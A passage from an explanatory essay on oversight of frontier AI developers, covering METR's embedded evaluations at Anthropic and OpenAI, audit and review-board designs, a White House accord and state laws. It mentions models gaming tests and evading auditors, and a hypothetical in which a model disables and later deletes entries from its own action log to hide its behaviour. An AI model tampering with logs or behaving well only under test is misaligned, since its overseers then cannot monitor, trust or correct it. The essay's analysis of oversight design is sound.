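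thezvi points to a larger gap, which is that none of the four assessments asks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. In a company where accounts of skipped reviews have come up under oath, this is an obvious thing to check. METR is free to comment on Anthropic's practices, so it could at least raise the question there.

OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. It also said that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and ITPro reports that it described the agreements as a first phase, with more to follow. That is plausible, since the investigators of the Hugging Face attack began with two days and ended with six days and much better data. But those investigators had told OpenAI in their drafts what was missing, and the company was under intense public pressure.

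The companies also have good reasons for some of their limits. Someone who stole details of a model's training could use them to build a competitor or a weapon, and each outsider with access is another possible source of leaks. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and others later probed its systems, though METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive. But the information companies most want to protect can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk, a person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters. Anthropic's offer of wide access with fixed redactions seems the better compromise, because an evaluator who has read such information in confidence can at least give an opinion on it.

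Another objection is that six people are too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs predicts that METR's team will spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. In his experience, auditors of large computer systems make real discoveries in the areas they reach and know little about the rest. John Strand, who owns another security firm, calls the announcement the best news he has seen all week.

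Both can be right, because finding a problem takes much less work than proving there are none. Suppose a company has ten serious problems scattered evenly through its work, and the evaluators have time to examine a fifth of it. If they choose that fifth at random, they have about an 89% chance of finding at least one problem, but on average they will find only two of the ten. If the company chooses which fifth they examine, their chance of finding anything could be zero. A small team can therefore be useful if it decides where to look, and METR has much more freedom to do that at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

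All of these evaluators depend on the companies they assess for access. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of their teams. METR depends on the companies less than a commercial firm would, because it doesn't charge for its assessments and had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it still needs them to grant access. One remedy is the power of Anthropic's trust to demand an outside review, because reviewers chosen by the trustees would not depend on the managers for access. The trust has not used this power, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, urged the trustees to use it next time.

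### The comparison with bank examiners

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared its scheme to banking, where regulators keep resident examiners inside the largest banks to spot risks before they harm the public. Both the examiners and the outside evaluators read internal documents, question staff and get to know the institution over time.

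American bank examiners work for regulators, and the law entitles them to see a bank's records and question its officers under oath. A large bank can't pick its examiners, keep them away from its most sensitive business or end the visit. If the examiners find something seriously wrong, their agency can fine the bank, order it to stop or remove its managers. Anthropic, by contrast, sets the limits of METR's access and could presumably let the arrangement lapse. METR's only sanctions are to publish what it has found, or to leave and say why. Krell thinks the comparison also works against Anthropic on practical grounds, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

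METR has one advantage over bank examiners in that it can tell the public what it thinks while there is still time to act. The law keeps most bank examination reports secret, so the public usually learns what examiners thought of a bank only after it fails. Examiners may also fail to use their legal power. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's examiners had identified many of its weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them fast enough.

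Infobae also lists four conditions that Anthropic thinks an evaluator should meet: expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. METR meets them fairly well. Banks have to let their examiners in, which gives bank examiners a fifth advantage that is not on the list.

### What METR's reviews have changed

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk assessments for a year before its staff got their laptops, so there is some record of how the company responds. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the claim that two Claude models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. Anthropic showed METR the full and redacted drafts of its report, so METR could judge what the public would not see.

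The next review led to a revision. METR (2026) assessed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February, and then a changed version received on 3 March. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match. Anthropic had already released the model, so the review could improve the explanation of the risk but could not affect the decision to release the model.

In May METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic's February Risk Report, which had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research and development. Again there were two rounds, and METR (2026) expected the public report to change. But even the updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim. METR depends on Anthropic for access, but it told the public that one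 of the company's main safety arguments was inadequate, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access. This is the best evidence so far that METR can be independent in practice.

It is harder to say whether the criticism changed Anthropic's mind. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security analyst's commentary, reports that by August the company rated this risk as "low" but sounded less sure of that rating because its models had become too capable for the best tests. That is a step towards METR's view. But the analyst describes "low" as the existing rating, and the models' greater capability would have been reason enough for doubt without the criticism.

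METR reviewed the August report in two parts. It published the part on misalignment on 20 October, 67 days after the report, and the part on automated research on 5 November, 83 days after the report. In the meantime, Anthropic released another model, Claude Opus 5.5, which METR had tested separately before its release. Reviews on this timetable can influence the next report more easily than the next model release. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish the next report by the middle of February 2027.

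## What would an effective review board at an AI developer look like, and what could enforce it?

A review body can change a decision only if it starts work before the decision is made and has a charter that specifies what its members may see and what they may stop. Researchers have proposed three kinds of review body for AI developers: an internal audit department, an ethics board and a team of outside auditors.

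### Auditors, boards and outside firms

Schuett proposes internal auditors who would tell the directors how far to trust the company's own safety tests. He thinks these tests may be unreliable for four reasons. Staff may never test for some dangerous abilities. Results from the laboratory may not carry over to ordinary use. The people who run tests during training often built the model and want to release it. Most tests record only what a model does, so their results would be misleading if a model could recognise a test and behave well until it ended.

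The auditors could compare the company's tests with those of other developers, sit in on discussions of the results, and check whether staff follow the intent of the safety framework or only its formal requirements. They could also take confidential reports from employees who fear their managers.

Schuett concedes that this would cause delays. OpenAI spent six months checking GPT-4 before releasing it, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in the company's methods, which could have added weeks or months. He argues that delay can be in a company's own interest, and points out that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But investors were reacting to an embarrassing product, not a dangerous one, so the example is weak evidence that markets reward caution. He also concedes that senior managers may capture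 the auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI.

Gomez and colleagues describe what such a department would examine. Tests of the models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they go out of date fastest and interfere most with releases. Checks on the surrounding systems, such as logging, access controls and incident response, stay valid longer. Checks on governance, meaning who may decide and who can object, cost least and last longest, but a company can pass them while its technical defences are failing. In 2017, attackers used a known flaw that Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had left unrepaired even though it had documented procedures for handling security incidents.

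The department would audit high-risk areas every year, and more often after an incident, and could do a rapid review in six to eight weeks. Even a rapid review would take up roughly 40% to 50% of the time between major model releases, which Gomez and colleagues cite as about 110 days. Auditors who can read policies but can't interview staff or see incident records can judge only how the rules are designed, not whether people follow them. When access is too narrow, Gomez and colleagues want auditors to tell the board that their assurance is limited.

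Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, divide the design of a board into five choices: its duties, legal structure, members, decision rules and resources. The legal structure largely determines the board's power. A board of employees has better contacts inside the company, but managers can disband it and nobody can enforce its decisions. A board that is a separate legal entity can sign a contract with the company that makes its decisions binding. Meta did this with its Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions about which posts stay on Facebook and Instagram. Meta also pays several years of the board's funding into a trust in advance, which makes it harder to punish the board by cutting its budget.

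A company that defies a binding decision still risks no more than a claim for breach of contract. Its directors might also keep a right to overrule the review board. Schuett and colleagues suggest, as one condition, that the directors should need as large a majority as the review board had. If four of five review board members voted to block a release, 80% of the directors would have to vote to go ahead. Schuett and colleagues would also bar the company from removing members over the substance of their decisions. They warn that routine procedural rules can make a review board ineffective. For example, if members cannot call their own emergency meetings, they can't respond to a problem discovered late.

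Brundage and colleagues propose relying on outside auditors. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much the auditors can see and how much they have to trust the company.

| Level | Length | What auditors see | What could still escape them | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and limited internal information about it | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
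| AAL-2 | Months at least | Also safety cases, decision records, samples of logs, and staff from several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Any system, process or decision, including the models' internal workings | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

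In January 2026, they recommended AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at that time and AAL-4 infeasible.

The proposals differ over independence and funding. Brundage and colleagues do not think internal audit alone is independent enough to give credible assurance. Schuett accepts that outsiders are an important complement to internal audit, while Gomez and colleagues would keep a permanent head of audit inside the company, partly to protect secrets. An internal department depends on the company for its budget, whereas Brundage and colleagues want to stop auditors depending on money from the companies they audit. They hoped for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

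The designs also differ in how much power they give reviewers. Both kinds of auditor report their findings to someone else, who decides what to do. Only the ethics board could have a binding vote, and Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to refuse to create one for that reason. They regard such a board as an extra layer of defence that mostly supports or duplicates other functions. This may understate its value, because few other functions at an AI developer can delay managers' decisions. None of these researchers can yet name an AI developer where their design prevented an accident.

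### A finding ten days before a release

Suppose a company plans to release a model in ten days. A tester gives the model 200 long tasks and finds that in three of them, the model switched off the log of its own actions after running into an obstacle. Two days later, engineers have a fix they believe works.

If the fix did nothing, the model would still do this in about 1.5% of runs, and there would be a 22% chance (0.985 to the power of 100) of seeing no cases in 100 new runs. With 300 runs, the chance falls to 1%. The company can do 50 runs a day, so 100 runs take two days and 300 take six.

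Under the first charter, the board is advisory. Its members are part-time, have no analysts and read what managers send them. The engineers do 100 runs and the problem does not recur. Five days before the release, the board receives a two-page summary that describes the problem as resolved. One member asks how many runs the engineers did and gets the answer the next day. Three days before the release, the board recommends 200 more runs, which would delay the release by about a day. The managers reply that the risk is small and that they will watch the model closely once customers have it, and they release it on time.

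The board's advice was good. Suppose that, before the new tests, the fix was equally likely to have worked completely or not at all. After 100 clean runs, there would still be an 18% chance that it had failed, and another 200 clean runs would have reduced that to about 1%. But the members were told late, could not check anything themselves and could not make the managers justify refusing the advice. They could still resign or protest in public. An advisory board can work well under a chief executive who wants its advice, but nothing in this charter ensures that the company will have such a chief executive.

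Under the second charter, the tester's report goes to the review board and the managers at the same time. The board has its own analysts and computing budget, and the company cannot release the model without the board's written consent. The directors can overrule the review board by a two-thirds vote, but must publish the decision and their reasons within a week.

The analysts start 300 runs as soon as the fix is ready, and finish two days before the release without seeing a repeat. But on tasks the analysts wrote themselves, the model leaves the log running and deletes entries from it. The fix had taught the model to avoid one action but hadn't taught it to stop hiding what it does. The board refuses consent, and the directors have to choose between a delay and a public explanation.

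This charter can fail too. If the analysts had only repeated the engineers' tasks, they would have seen 300 clean runs and approved the model, and their approval would have carried more weight than the advisory board's. Managers may call the next model a minor update that needs no consent, so the charter has to define a minor update. It also has to give testers a direct route to the board, because the tester's supervisor may ask him to keep quiet until he is certain. Finally, it has to require a release to wait if too few board members can attend a meeting.

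The duty to publish, like the British rule on rejected advice, may lead directors to press review board members to soften their objection so that there is no overruling to announce. If directors do overrule the board, they may remove so much technical detail from their published reasons that nobody outside can judge them.

### How AI differs from reactors and bridges

During those ten days the company's own staff may be using the model, and neither charter covers that use. Unlike a bridge design, an AI model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The board's charter should also cover earlier decisions, such as starting a large training run, connecting a model to internal systems, or testing whether it can break into computers.

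The ACRS had the plans for the Fermi reactor for more than a year, but AI developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding that was accurate when it was made may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the conditions it depends on, such as the version of the model and its safeguards, and to lapse when those change. In the example, the board's consent should apply only to the exact version that the analysts tested.

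Bridge engineers also have a design code. The firms in Miami misused theirs, but investigators could afterwards calculate how much force the joint should have resisted. AI has no comparable code that specifies, for example, how often a model may switch off its log. Schuett notes that audit methods for frontier AI do not yet exist and would soon be out of date if they did. A first standard for AI evaluations, AEF-1, has rules on evaluators' independence, but a board can't use them to decide how much misbehaviour to accept. The board's members have to set their own limits, preferably before they see the results.

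Experts are scarce, and many hold shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit and make everyone else on the team disclose theirs. Recent employees could do narrow technical jobs under an independent lead. This is a reasonable compromise, though the lead may have to rely on a former employee if no one else on the team can interpret the evidence.

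### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments. Each company will have internal controls on its models during training and deployment, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board of directors. The committee will receive reports from the other three groups and make sure the company corrects any problems.

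This is close to a combination of the researchers' proposals, and it covers training as well as release. But the outside auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls would pass if they worked as designed. None of the four commitments mentions delaying a release or publishing a finding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards.

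If a company ignores its committee, nobody can enforce the accord against it. The promise may still have some legal effect, because a state could accuse a company of misleading the public if it broke the promise. California already makes this kind of accusation against OpenAI.

### What the statutes require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, describe in it the internal governance that puts it into practice, and follow it. The law does not require a review board. But if a company's framework gives a committee the right to approve each release, releasing a model without that approval breaks the law, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

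That gives the company's lawyers a reason to promise the committee as little as possible. Critics found that the framework OpenAI wrote to comply with the law left out the main duty of its Safety Advisory Group. The penalty is also small, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company covered.

Two other parts of SB 53 may help reviewers more. Developers must regularly summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, which covers some of the danger before release. The law also protects employees who work on such risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, so a staff analyst could go to the attorney general if managers ignored the board.

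New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows much the same model as the California law. It adds an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the California law by calling for outside audits of large developers.

Two Californian bills concern the reviewers. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and given certified companies a defence against some lawsuits. Companies would have had a strong reason to seek review, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. The main safeguard was the attorney general's power to withdraw a certifier's approval. AB 1405 would make AI auditors register with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct,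 but it would not help an honest auditor whose client ignores the findings.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring an internal review body. Gomez and colleagues explain that, under its eighth commitment, a company must make somebody responsible for assuring the board, or an equivalent body, that it manages systemic risk adequately. The company can choose its own staff or outsiders for this role. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must comply with the AI Act behind it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission has no duty to act when a company overrules its reviewers, but their written objection would be useful evidence if it already had doubts about the company.

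### Directors' duties

Shareholders can also sue directors under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated. In 2015, listeria in Blue Bell ice cream killed three people. A shareholder sued the company's directors, and in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety, so the court could infer that the directors had made no good-faith effort to monitor the company's most important risk.

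A Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety before the first 737 MAX crash, and according to the complaint, the directors treated that crash mainly as a public relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience. Both courts decided only that the shareholders' cases could proceed, not that the directors were liable.

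An AI developer's directors would be unwise to have no system for hearing about dangerous models. But the law lets them discuss a review board's objection and reject it in good faith, and a shareholder who sues has to prove something close to deliberate neglect. In 2025 Delaware narrowed the records that shareholders can usually demand, mostly to formal ones such as minutes and board papers. A charter that requires directors to record every objection in their minutes therefore gives shareholders evidence they might not otherwise get.

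These suits also protect the company's interests rather than those of outsiders. The shareholder sues on the company's behalf, so any money goes to the company, and harm to outsiders matters only if it also harms the company.

### Does internal review delay regulation?

Critics of self-regulation suspect that companies create review bodies to persuade lawmakers to wait. The accord gives this suspicion some support. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the president called the approach "self-policing" and that it came as calls for regulation were growing. The Western Journal described the White House as trying to avoid "the heavy hand of regulation". If the threat of legislation fades, a company can weaken or abolish a review body it set up voluntarily, as Google did with its advisory council.

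Schuett wants companies to set up internal audit now, but he agrees that nobody should rely on them to do it voluntarily. He expects that regulation will eventually be necessary and may require companies to have internal auditors, as in other industries. Voluntary bodies can prepare for such a law by training reviewers and revealing which powers they lack. But in nuclear power, ten years passed between the AEC's first safety committee and the law that protected its successor, and AI developers may release dozens of models in a similar period.

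The accord's signers acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Their response to a bill that does so will be better evidence of their intentions than the accord is. The bill would also need to add what the accord lacks, including a regulator who receives the committee's reports and a duty to explain any decision to overrule the committee. A federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, around the start of February 2027.
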